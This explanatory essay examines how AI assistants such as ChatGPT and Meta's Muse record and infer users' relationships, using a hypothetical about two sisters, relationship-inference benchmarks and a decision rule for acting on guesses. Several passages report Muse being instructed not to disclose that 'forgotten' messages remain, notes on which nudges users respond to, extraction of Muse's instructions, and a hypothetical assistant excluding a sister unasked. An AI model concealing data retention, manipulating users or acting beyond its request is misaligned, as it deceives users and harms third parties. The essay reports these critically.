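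ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked. To find requests, the researchers searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found 84. The terms they list are English, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed two out of three, ChatGPT would have created almost nine in ten entries on its own. OpenAI explains in its help pages that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request.

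The researchers then had GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, label the entries. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of them and the law's "special category" data, such as information about health or religion, in 7%. Health information was in the memory of 35% of the users, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. Two of the researchers checked 100 English entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time, so the 28% is approximate. It is probably also low, since the legal definition covers any information about an identifiable person, which would include nearly everything saved in a named user's account.

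GPT-4o also labeled 52% of the entries as psychological, using seven categories such as emotions, beliefs and desires. Agreement was much higher here. The two annotators agreed with each other 96% of the time, and their labels matched the model's 93% of the time. But "psychological" is a broad label. Nearly three quarters of these entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, while 14% recorded emotions. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT favors lasting characteristics over passing states. That is sensible in general but risky for Maya. A system with this tendency might skip the true entry "Maya is angry with Priya tonight" and save "Maya wants to cut off contact with Priya", which may be false.

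The study's figure of 84% for entries grounded in what users said is the average share of an entry's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history. That history includes earlier memory entries, so some of the matches come from ChatGPT's own writing. The figure falls to 47% when entries are compared with the triggering message alone. Shared words are also weak evidence that an entry is right, because "Priya is done with Maya" would score as well as "Maya is done with Priya".

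A second test comes closer to the question. GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's history and rated how well the history supported it:

| Support in the user's history | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two researchers rated 50 of these cases and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. One weakly supported entry was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. Some of the ratings were too low because ChatGPT had drawn on uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. The study's categories do not separate statements about the user from statements about other people, so these figures do not show how well ChatGPT describes someone else, such as the user's sister.

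The researchers also trained small open models to predict which memory ChatGPT would save and to suggest a less revealing question. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 questions, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewritten versions less revealing, and the answers remained similar. Maya could ask how people usually handle an unpaid loan to a relative, which would keep Priya out of the record, but she would lose much of the benefit of telling a personal assistant about her life.

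### Muse's pages on the people around its users

Muse stores its notes as text files on the user's cloud machine, along with some of Meta's instructions to Muse. Users can open these files, and reporters have used them to describe the record. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Muse updates its notes every hour. The notes cover the user and anyone the user has mentioned in chats or in messages and emails that Muse has read, including people who don't use Muse. They record how the user and each contact met, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and "tensions and alliances" within the user's social group.

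WIRED reported on instructions for Meta's Muse AI that the AI safety researcher Karan Joshi had extracted. According to Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), each person's page has six headings: Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening. The relationship section covers how close the two people are, how they treat each other and what the relationship seems to need. Strengthening lists ways to improve it, such as conversation starters and dates to remember. Muse should use only the evidence it has and treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page.

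Priya's page might list the $800 under Open Threads, their mother's care under In common, and a friendly message before the birthday under Strengthening. This is far more useful than the single word "estranged" because it records both the quarrel and the cooperation. The rule against invention addresses a real weakness of language models, but it would not prevent the model from writing "estranged", since the model would be overinterpreting Maya's message, which is real evidence. The published instructions show only what Meta wants Muse to write. No one seems to have checked a sample of the finished pages with the people they describe.

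TIME found instructions for Muse to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to note which prompts they respond to. One internal example reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Such notes could also help someone manipulate the user. Muse reviews the day's conversations every night. It adapts its way of talking and picks up inside jokes so that its relationship with the user feels continuous.

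Some of what Muse learns leaves the user's machine. Under its instructions, Muse agents "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when nudges work best, after removing names and other identifying details. A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company uses these de-identified lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another's. A lesson drawn from a particular family's quarrel would be harder to disguise than one about late-evening nudges, because the details that make it useful may also identify the family.

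Meta's spokesperson did not dispute the findings and said that Muse remembers what matters to users, "including information about others that you choose to share", in order to be helpful. The spokesperson also pointed to users' control over access and to the "forget" command. "Choose" describes Maya typing her complaint to the assistant better than it describes her connecting her inbox, which lets Muse read years of mail that other people wrote.

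When a user asks Muse to forget something, the message that contained it may remain in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to mention this. If Maya asked Muse to forget the quarrel, the entry on Priya's page could disappear while the original complaint stayed in the chat. It is unclear whether a later update could recreate the entry from the old message.

Meta can technically read these records for now. In its launch post, Meta (2026) promised a version called Muse Confidential VM for later in the year, which would encrypt the user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds. It was not available when TIME published its report on 6 October, and Meta does not seem to have announced its release since. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that, under the current design, the user's machine holds the main copy of the data, and Muse sends limited data elsewhere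 to run the language model and monitor the service. Text from Priya's page would therefore have to leave the machine whenever the model needed it.

### The model's internal picture of the user

A language model can also form a picture of its user without writing anything down. As it reads, it converts the text into long lists of numbers and computes its next words from them. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues examined these numbers in several openly available chatbots and found patterns that corresponded to the chatbots' guesses about the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. Each pattern was a direction, roughly a weighted sum of the numbers that rises or falls with the guess. The researchers' analysis suggested that these guesses helped determine the chatbots' answers, and the researchers could change the style and content of the answers by altering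 the numbers directly.

The software saves a memory entry such as "Maya and Priya are estranged" as text, so it persists between conversations, and Maya can read and delete it if the product lets her. The model's internal picture of the relationship exists only while the model is processing text, and the model forms it again from whatever is in the context window. Reading that picture requires access to the model's inner workings and the skill to interpret them.

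The study covered four facts about the user and no relationships, so it does not show that models represent an estrangement between sisters in the same way. If they do, the written record would influence that representation through the context window. Deleting an entry would remove its influence, but the model could still draw the same conclusion again. Maya could remove "estranged" from Priya's page, send another bitter message the next day, and get a reply that treats the two of them as estranged.

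## How reliably relationships and norms can be inferred

Nobody seems to have measured how often an assistant is right when it concludes that two sisters are estranged. To measure this, researchers would need real conversations, the assistant's conclusions and honest answers from both sisters. They have instead tested simpler judgments, such as whether two people have met before, whether they are friends or relatives, and how a group expects its members to reply. Models mostly score poorly on these when they have only text. People often do no better, so some of the difficulty comes from the conversations themselves.

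### Telling friends from strangers

Whether two people already know each other is a good test question because it has a definite answer. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 20-second clips of conversations between 96 pairs of people, one clip per pair. Half the pairs already knew each other and half were meeting for the first time. Every pair discussed the same kind of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so judges had to rely on how the two people talked. The researchers tested 26 models on transcripts, sound recordings or videos with sound, and recruited about 90 people to judge the clips in each medium.

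| Medium | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model | Acquainted pairs the best model recognized | Strangers it recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% | 39.6% | 93.8% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 91.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, and neither people nor models reliably beat that from transcripts. Both did better with sound. The best model's score did not differ significantly from people's majority vote in any medium. Most models stayed close to guessing, and only three of the 26, all from Google, reliably beat it.

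The last two columns show that the best models got there by answering "stranger" most of the time. Signal detection theory separates this kind of leaning from real skill. Suppose each clip gives the judge an impression of familiarity, which can be weak or strong. Acquainted pairs tend to give a stronger impression than strangers, but the two groups overlap. The judge picks a cut-off and answers "familiar" whenever the impression is above it. Two numbers then describe the judge:

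d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of acquainted pairs the judge calls familiar, and the false-alarm rate is the share of pairs of strangers the judge calls familiar. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ measures how far apart the two groups are for this judge. c measures how far the judge's cut-off is from the midpoint between them, and a positive value means the judge leans toward answering "stranger".

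On video, the best model had a hit rate of 41.7% and a false-alarm rate of 8.3%. After a small correction for sample size, these rates give a d′ of 1.12 and a c of 0.77, compared with 1.16 and 0.06 for the majority vote of the human raters. The model could tell the groups apart about as well as the majority vote, but it needed much stronger evidence to answer "familiar". With its cut-off at the midpoint, the model should score about 71%, close to the majority vote's 72%. Girard and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the true proportions can correct a pure bias of this kind.

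Models varied widely in whether they leaned toward judging pairs to be strangers or acquaintances. Working from transcripts, one version of Meta's Muse Spark recognized only 4 of the 48 acquainted pairs, while a Mistral model judged 42 of the 48 pairs of strangers to be acquainted. Girard and colleagues doubt that the models have just learned that strangers are more common in real life, because then they should all lean the same way. Two assistants could therefore store opposite conclusions from the same messages, even though neither had detected much about the relationship.

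The raters' accuracy depended far more on which pair they were judging than on who they were, and a handful of pairs drew mostly wrong answers in all three media. Raters who considered themselves socially intelligent did no better with sound or video.

### Naming the relationship

An assistant usually has more than twenty seconds of conversation to read. *Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University, used 607 full conversations from the collection that also supplied the FriendBench clips. The speakers knew each other in 441 of them: 273 were between friends, 102 between relatives, 51 between romantic partners and 15 between coworkers. From the transcripts alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini separated familiar people from strangers with 67.7% accuracy. When the speakers knew each other, it named the type of relationship correctly 42.6% of the time.

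Both figures are lower than a fixed answer would achieve. Answering "familiar" every time would be right for 72.7% of the conversations, and answering "friends" every time would be right for 61.9% of the familiar ones. The model may still have detected some differences between relationships, because always giving the most common answer can produce high accuracy without detecting any.

Macro F1 is a fairer measure here. For each category, F1 combines precision (how many of the judge's "family" answers were right) with recall (how many of the family conversations the judge found):

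F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so the 15 coworker conversations count as much as the 273 between friends. Always answering "familiar" gives an F1 of 84.2% for familiar pairs and zero for strangers, for a macro F1 of 42.1%.

| Method, transcripts only | Familiar or stranger: accuracy | Familiar or stranger: macro F1 | Type: accuracy | Type: macro F1 over the four types |
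|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 72.7% | 42.1% | 61.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.7% | 60.4% | 42.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, three competing copies | 71.2% | 62.5% | 46.0% | 31.0% |

The last column averages the paper's scores for the four relationship types that occur in the test set. The paper reports a lower macro F1 of 11.3% for GPT-5 mini on type, apparently because its average includes labels that never occur there. By the last column's measure, the model does infer some information about relationship type from the text, but it recognized only 2 of the 102 family conversations, a serious weakness in a tool meant to help with family life.

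The last row shows one of the methods Guan and colleagues designed. Three copies of the model propose answers, a judge compares them in pairs and eliminates the weakest, and the remaining copies revise their answers for a final round. This helped a little. Using a newer model did not help. GPT-5.4 scored 65.7% and 41.4%, and at its highest reasoning setting it named the type correctly only 25.5% of the time. Guan and colleagues suspect that long chains of deduction don't help because the task depends on combining faint clues from many turns.

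People also struggled. On 50 of the transcripts, readers who were native English speakers were right 70.6% of the time about familiarity and 29.6% about type, while GPT-5 mini scored 76.0% and 48.7%. The readers' agreement with each other was also low, at about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A speaker's voice carries much of the information about relationships that a transcript lacks. In *DyShip*, Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on about 580 hours of labeled speech from the same collection, and the best one separated familiar people from strangers with 87.8% accuracy. Another judged whether the speakers were related with 85.2% accuracy, but answering "not related" every time would score about 83%. The 607 test conversations come from only 55 pairs of people, so these results depend on few relationships. An assistant that reads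 only mail and chat would not have access to voices, though one that joins meetings would.

Reading more conversations between the same two people also helps. Jia, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *DDRel*, asked people to choose among 13 types of relationship for pairs of film characters. They were right 38.5% of the time after reading one scene and 63.5% after reading all the scenes the pair shared. A language model of that period barely improved, from 39.4% to 39.7%. An assistant with years of Maya's mail has the advantage of more to read, like the people who read all the scenes, if it can connect what it reads. But the test was easier than real life in one respect, because Jia and colleagues kept only the 47% of pairs to which the person labeling them could assign a clear type, even with plot summaries.

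Nearly all of this evidence is in English, and FriendBench's human raters all lived in the United States. One exception is a 2026 test by Eunsu Kim and colleagues that used English and Korean dialogues. Girard and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored well above chance on it. Little is known about how much accuracy an assistant loses when a family writes in Portuguese or mixes two languages.

These tests also leave out explicit relationship labels, which an assistant usually has. For example, Maya calls Priya "my sister", her phone lists their mother as "Mom", and a manager's job title is in the email signature. An assistant therefore rarely has to guess the label, and its harder task is to judge how well people get on and which rules their group follows.

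### Judging quality and group rules

PIVOTS-Bench, which has six scales, comes closest to testing judgments of quality. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched their key exactly on a five-point scale, so random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 averaged 57% on clips of everyday scenes and 59% on more serious YouTube conversations. Those scores may be too high, because GPT-5 also wrote the first draft of the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used to write the key, scored 48% and 55%.

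On the scale from pleasant to hostile, which matters most for a word like "estranged", Gemini scored only 34% and 32%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to tone of voice, because most of the models they tested cannot process audio. When they removed the sound from the input of a model that can, its average score on the everyday scenes fell by 8 points. An assistant reading Dev's "you're useless" in a chat also has no tone of voice to interpret.

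The models relied on more than explicit relationship terms. When the researchers replaced words such as "father" and "boss" with neutral placeholders, an open model working from text lost only 2 to 4 points, though its scores were already low, at 31% and 38%.

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests whether models can infer group norms from 38 group chats written with the help of a language model. In each chat, the members follow a rule that nobody states. One group of college friends, for instance, answers bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. The tested model reads the chat and writes the next message, and another model judges whether the message follows the rule. The tested model gets three attempts per chat and passes if at least two follow the rule.

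Eight models passed 33% of the time on average when the researchers only asked for the next message. The average rose to 46% when the instructions mentioned that the group might have a relevant norm, but the gain varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 37% to 84% and Claude Fable 5 from 47% to 82%, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed and one Mistral model got worse. The two strongest models could evidently find the norm in most of these chats, but often didn't use it until the instructions mentioned that there might be one. Developers could easily add such an instruction to an assistant.

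The 33% covers only chats in which an ordinary polite reply would break the rule, so it is not a general failure rate. Winiarek and colleagues dropped the other chats because they could not be used to measure adaptation. One Gemini model screened the chats and another judged the answers, which may have raised or lowered Gemini's own score. The chats also contain clear examples of people following the rule, whereas a rule of silence like that of Tom's friends leaves no such examples.

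*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), by two of the same researchers, tested how models respond when they break a hidden norm in a simulated chat and other members react. Claude Opus 4.7 apologized, retracted or changed its manner within three turns after 84% of these reactions, and the weakest of the six models did so after 58%. The models responded in one of these ways after 80% of direct complaints but only 61% of mocking imitations. An assistant in Maya's group chat would probably recognize "We don't go there" as a complaint, but it might treat a friend's parody of its last message as a joke.

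Some of the failures came from a default to casual address. Models complied 99% of the time when a group used first names and casual address, but only 64% of the time when it expected formal address. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer later mistakes when they had seen more examples of the norm before their first mistake, but the number of examples made no measurable difference for the four open models. Like LoSoNA, SCENE tests one norm at a time in short, invented English chats, whereas Maya's friends have many norms, some of which conflict.

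Conventions also change, and memory systems handle change badly. *GroupMemBench* (2026) tests them on questions about long simulated conversations with many participants. The best system averaged 46.0%. It scored 37.7% on terms whose meaning depends on who is using them and 27.1% on information that had since changed. A simple keyword search matched or beat most of the specialized systems, which suggests that they discard useful details when they condense conversations into memories. If Tom's friends began to talk openly about his drinking in August, such a system might well still report the old rule in October.

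*GroupChat-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can follow relationships as they change, using scripts from television shows with about 1,300 conversations over five seasons. Kim, Yang and colleagues found limits in existing memory systems and got better results with one that keeps the original conversations alongside structured notes.

### Where wrong entries come from

The clearest evidence on how errors arise concerns facts about users themselves. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had Llama 3.3 list lasting traits of 77 users from their conversations, which were real for 47 users and synthetic for 30. Hired annotators marked each trait as accepted, rejected or uncertain. The share of problematic traits was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations, so tests on synthetic conversations probably make these systems look better than they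 are.

GPT-5.4 categorized the reasons behind the uncertain cases. In 54%, the model had inferred a lasting trait from narrow evidence, such as that someone "is learning French" from a single translation request. In 20%, the visible conversation did not support the trait at all. In 16%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as five years of marketing experience that appeared only in a fictional cover letter.

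The annotators agreed with each other only modestly, and they judged whether the text supported a trait, not whether the person had it. Even so, an assistant could easily make the same mistakes about relationships. It might conclude from one bad evening that Maya and Priya are estranged. If Maya asked for help with a short story about two sisters who never speak, it could store the plot as family history.

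An assistant inferring a relationship often hears from only one side, which is mostly not a problem when it infers traits. Maya may describe the loan, the phone call and Priya's tone honestly and in detail, but Priya might add that she had offered to pay in installments. None of the benchmarks above gives a model one person's account and checks its conclusion against the other person's. PIVOTS-Bench tests whether a model can infer how each person sees the relationship, but the model is shown both people, and outside annotators supply both reference answers.

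People also don't report their relationships evenly. Suppose Maya and Priya are in touch 60 times in a month and three of those contacts go badly. Maya tells the assistant about all three, because she wants advice or wants to complain, and mentions only one of the 57 that went well. Three quarters of what the assistant hears about Priya is negative, although 95% of their contacts were fine. The real imbalance will vary from person to person. An assistant with access to the sisters' messages would see more of their ordinary contact, but a model that selects what to save may skip it because nothing notable happened.

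Entries that were correct when the assistant recorded them can mislead it later. If two sisters quarrel by text and then make up over lunch, their messages may never mention the reconciliation, so the assistant would have no evidence that its record is out of date.

When an assistant confuses two people and stores them as one, the error is harder to notice than most because each stored fact can be true. For example, if Maya's cousin Samir has lost his job and her manager Samantha is planning a team dinner, an assistant that stores both facts under "Sam" could suggest that Maya comfort her manager about losing her job. Group chats and forwarded emails increase the risk because they contain words from people other than the sender.

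A model can infer a user's social group from stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypically linked to a particular group. They used probes, small programs trained to read a model's internal numbers, to see which group the model assigned the user to. In Google's Gemma 2, the probe detected "Asian" in 7% of conversations without stereotypes and 99% of those with stereotypically Asian topics, although the user never mentioned race.

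Even when users stated their gender, the probes found that Llama 3.1 assigned the wrong one up to 39% of the time when they went on to discuss interests associated with another gender. Little of this was visible to users. The models rarely gave the stereotyped answer when asked directly, "What is my gender?" The stereotyped gender was more likely to appear in advice or stories, mainly from Gemma. All three models were small, and current products may behave differently.

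The same thing could happen with relationships if a model assumes that two women who share an apartment are roommates, or that a daughter is the one caring for an aging parent. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) describes a way to check, which is to change only the characters' names in film dialogues from DDRel and see whether a model still predicts a romance. The DDRel test set contains no romantic dialogue between two people of the same gender, so the researchers had to start from 327 dialogues between a man and a woman. For the same reason, a model that mistook every same-sex couple for friends would not score any lower on that test set.

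### Why most alarms about rare conditions are false

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose Maya has 40 contacts and is estranged from two of them. Her assistant checks all 40 with a detector that is right 90% of the time, both for people she is estranged from and for everyone else. On average it produces these results:

| | Estranged (2 people) | Not estranged (38 people) |
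|---|---|---|
| Flagged as estranged | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 34.2 |

Only 1.8 of the 5.6 people the detector flags are really estranged from Maya, so about a third of its flags are correct (1.8 ÷ 5.6 = 32%). An assistant that never flagged anyone would be right about 38 of the 40 people, or 95%. It would be more accurate than the detector but would find no estrangements.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Before any evidence, the odds that a given contact is estranged are 2 to 38, or 1 to 19. A flag is nine times as likely for an estranged contact as for any other contact (90% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%.

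Reducing false alarms would increase the share of correct flags far more than catching more of the true cases. If the detector found 99% of the estranged contacts instead of 90%, about 34% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise that share to 83%. A cautious cut-off is therefore sensible for estrangement, even though a similar lean toward "stranger" looked like a fault in FriendBench, where half of the pairs were acquainted.

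It also helps to check only relationships that show some sign of trouble. If Maya has complained about eight people, including both of the people she is estranged from, the same detector would on average flag 1.8 people correctly and 0.6 wrongly, so three quarters of its flags would be right. But it would probably be less accurate on those eight than on the full list, because people she complains about but isn't estranged from are the hardest to classify.

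A second sign helps much more if it is independent of the first. Two independent signs, each as strong as the detector's flag, would raise the probability to 81%. Another late-night complaint from Maya about the same $800 would add much less, because it comes from the same person in the same mood. A message from Priya saying she won't attend anything Maya organizes would be far better evidence.

The 90% accuracy assumed in this example is generous. In signal detection theory, a detector with 90% accuracy on both groups has a d′ of about 2.6, more than twice the best model's score in FriendBench. Judging familiarity is different from judging estrangement, but the benchmarks give no evidence that estrangement is easier to infer from text.

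### What the remedies can fix

A calibrated assistant would at least store the estrangement at 32% instead of 90%. To find the right number, its developers need many past claims of each kind, along with the correct answers. Suppose an assistant stores 100 entries at 90% confidence. Eighty are simple facts, such as where the user works, and all are right. The other twenty describe the quality of relationships, and half are wrong. Ninety of the 100 entries are correct, so the assistant looks perfectly calibrated, although its confidence in the relationship claims is far too high. The calibration scores Shaikh and colleagues reported would not reveal such a gap, because they do not separate claims about relationships from other facts.

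Provenance lets someone check an inference against the evidence, though it doesn't make the inference more accurate by itself. Zhang, Liu and August tested such a check by training a small model on the annotators' judgments to flag traits that the conversation did not support. The original model then revised or removed those traits. In a trial with 250 traits, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

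The checker caught 93% of the problematic traits, but about four in ten of the traits it flagged were fine. GPT-5.4 caught 48% with the annotators' instructions and 97% with instructions that described the common errors, but in the second case fewer than half of its flags were correct. False flags matter less here than in the estrangement example, because a flag only leads to a more careful sentence. "Maya asked for one French translation" is harder to dispute than "Maya is learning French", but less useful. The check also only compares an entry with the conversation, so it would catch "estranged" but not "Maya feels that Priya only calls when she wants something", even if that feeling is unfair to Priya.

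Expiry dates are one way to handle old entries, though they seem to have had little direct testing on relationships. Labels such as "sister" should never expire, and an entry about one evening's anger might last a week. But no expiry date suits "estranged", because some estrangements last for decades and their entries would be deleted along with the mistaken ones. When the date arrives, the assistant could instead keep only what it knows for certain, that the sisters quarreled in May and that it has heard nothing since.

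User correction works best for labels, mixed-up names and the user's own feelings. Maya, for example, can see at once that the unemployed Sam is her cousin. But she has to find the entry to correct it, preferably before the assistant uses it. Even then, the correction may not reach every part of the system. The users in Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations would have had this problem if they had tried to correct the gender the models had inferred.

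Maya can't correct errors that she shares with the assistant. If she wrongly believes that Priya resents her, she will leave the entry "Priya resents Maya" in place. She may approve a wrong entry about what Tom's friends want, because she is only guessing too. She also can't correct an omission that she never learns about, such as a cousin whom the assistant stopped suggesting for family events. An assistant that learns from her corrections would treat whatever she left unchanged as accurate, and would become more confident in similar inferences. Only Priya, Tom's friends and the cousin could correct these errors, and they have no access to the record.

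## When an inference is good enough to act on

Suppose Maya's assistant estimates an 80% chance that she and Priya are estranged. Whether that is good enough depends on how the assistant uses the guess. It can leave the guess in its records, let it influence an answer, base a suggestion on it, or act on it, and a mistake usually does more harm at each step.

### From a stored guess to a sent invitation

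If the entry is wrong but the assistant never uses it, Priya loses nothing for now, unless somebody else gets hold of the record.

Then Maya asks for help with a message to the family about her mother's party. The model's context window includes the entry "estranged from her sister Priya," so the model writes warm lines for everyone else and a stiff one for Priya. Maya may notice the stiffness, but she can't see which entry caused it, so she is unlikely to correct the entry.

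A mistaken inference is easier to catch when the assistant presents it as a suggestion. The assistant might write, "I've left Priya off the draft guest list because you two aren't speaking. Is that right?" Maya can see both the inference and its consequence, and she can say no in a few seconds. The question still takes some of her attention, and it makes leaving Priya out the default.

If the assistant acts, it sends 20 invitations but none to Priya, who hears about her own mother's party from an aunt. Maya can apologize and send a late invitation, but Priya will know she wasn't on the first list.

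An approval step may not prevent this. Muse asks before it sends an email, but if an assistant asks Maya to approve 20 invitations, she has to notice the one name missing from the list.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints guidance for Anthropic's Claude models that generally sets a higher standard for actions nobody asked for. The guidance compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Maya asked for a party plan but didn't ask the assistant to exclude her sister, so the higher standard would apply to the omission.

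### The rule for acting on a guess

The usual rule comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper about a Microsoft program called LookOut. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

There are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The decision depends on two differences between these numbers. The benefit B is how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the guess is right. The cost C is how much worse it is to act when the guess is wrong. If p is the probability that the guess is right, then:

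expected gain from acting = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Acting on an inference has a positive expected gain when p is greater than C / (B + C), where p is the probability that the inference is correct, B is the benefit of acting on a correct inference, and C is the harm of acting on a wrong one. If B and C are equal, the program should act only when p is above 0.5. If C is four times B, it should act only when p is above 0.8.

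The threshold for acting changes with the situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to give wanted help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or, like users of Maes and Kozierok's agents, set the thresholds directly.

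In this rule, p is the probability that the user wants the action, which can be much lower than the probability that a stored fact is true. Maya may be estranged from Priya and still want her at their mother's seventieth birthday. If there is a 50% chance that Maya would want Priya there despite an estrangement, then an 80% chance that they are estranged gives only a 40% chance that Maya wants Priya left out.

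### Adding the harm to Priya

Horvitz's utilities measure value for the user, so Priya's feelings count only to the extent that they matter to Maya. To include her, add the harm D that she suffers if the assistant wrongly leaves her out:

expected gain from acting = p × B − (1 − p) × (C + D)

The threshold is now (C + D) / (B + C + D). Suppose B, the benefit to Maya of avoiding an awkward decision, is 1, and C, the harm to her of having to apologize for a mistake, is also 1. Being left out of her mother's party is much worse for Priya, so let D be 8. The assistant should then act only if the probability that its inference is right is above 0.9, rather than the 0.5 that would be enough if only Maya counted.

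Now suppose p, the probability that leaving Priya out is right, is 0.8. If the assistant counts only Maya, acting yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it would send the invitations without Priya. If it counts both sisters, acting yields 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0.

LookOut's other option was to ask. Suppose a question costs Maya 0.1 in time and attention, and her answer settles the matter. The assistant then leaves Priya out only when that is right, so asking yields 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Asking produces two new thresholds, one between waiting and asking and another between asking and acting:

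| Whose costs count | Wait below | Ask between | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's only | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Maya's and Priya's | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.99 | 0.99 |

Counting the effects on Priya doesn't change when the assistant should start asking, because in this model asking Maya does Priya no harm. But it almost eliminates the cases in which the assistant should act without asking. If p were 32%, the share of correct flags in the earlier estrangement example, acting would yield −5.8 and asking would yield 0.22.

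In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models. Their agent estimates how much a user's answer would improve its decision and subtracts the effort the user would spend answering. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

An assistant can also look for evidence before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out how long an agent should search when human attention is limited. In one worked case, the best policy is to ask at once if the penalty for a question is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Maya's assistant could check whether she has invited Priya to anything since May.

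According to Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, an agent should act when one action is acceptable under every remaining possibility, and ask when each possibility has an acceptable action but no single action suits them all. For example, an assistant can reserve a table for 21 people now and settle the guest list later. Horvitz similarly recommends "doing less", but doing it correctly, when a program is uncertain.

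### What the rule leaves out

The calculation assumes that p is accurate. An assistant that reports 95% confidence but is right only half the time would pass the 0.9 threshold and lose 4 points on average each time it acted.

Nobody can measure D, and the 8 is invented, but a rough comparison is sometimes enough. When p is 0.8, acting is a mistake if D exceeds 3, so a designer only has to judge whether exclusion would hurt Priya more than three times as much as a correct guess would help Maya. But the rule also assumes that one person's hurt can be traded against another's convenience. If B were large enough, the rule would allow a serious risk to Priya for Maya's benefit, which many people would reject regardless of the numbers.

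The formula also assumes that the assistant must decide now. If the party is two months away, the assistant can wait for a message that shows how the sisters are getting on, but only if it hasn't sent the invitations. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that handing a decision to someone else is most useful before the agent commits itself, and may become less useful as side effects accumulate. If the assistant asks only after it has sent some of the invitations, asking can't stop Priya from hearing about those.

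Questions become less useful as the assistant asks more of them. At a penalty of 0.1 each, eleven questions outweigh the benefit of one successful errand, and the larger danger is that Maya stops reading them. If she taps "yes" every time, asking about Priya yields −1.1, which is worse than acting without asking. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could reduce this problem. It interrupts only when the expected benefit justifies it, and otherwise holds what it has prepared for a later reply or stores it silently. Maya's assistant could hold its question about Priya until Maya next opened the party plan.

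Even if Maya answers carefully, nobody has asked Priya. Maya knows whether she wants her sister there, but she may be wrong about whether Priya would come or how much being left out would hurt Priya. If Maya's answer were right 90% of the time instead of always, the value of asking would fall from 0.7 to 0.44. Their mother, whose party it is, might also have a view.

### How researchers test proactive assistants

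Tests of proactive assistants mostly measure whether the user wanted the help. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate 32 people at home for 14 days. Every 2.5 minutes, an assistant could make a recommendation or stay silent. Another model, acting for the user, gave it up to four points, one each for suiting the person's preferences, coming at the right frequency, coming at the right time, and being clear while respecting the person's safety and privacy.

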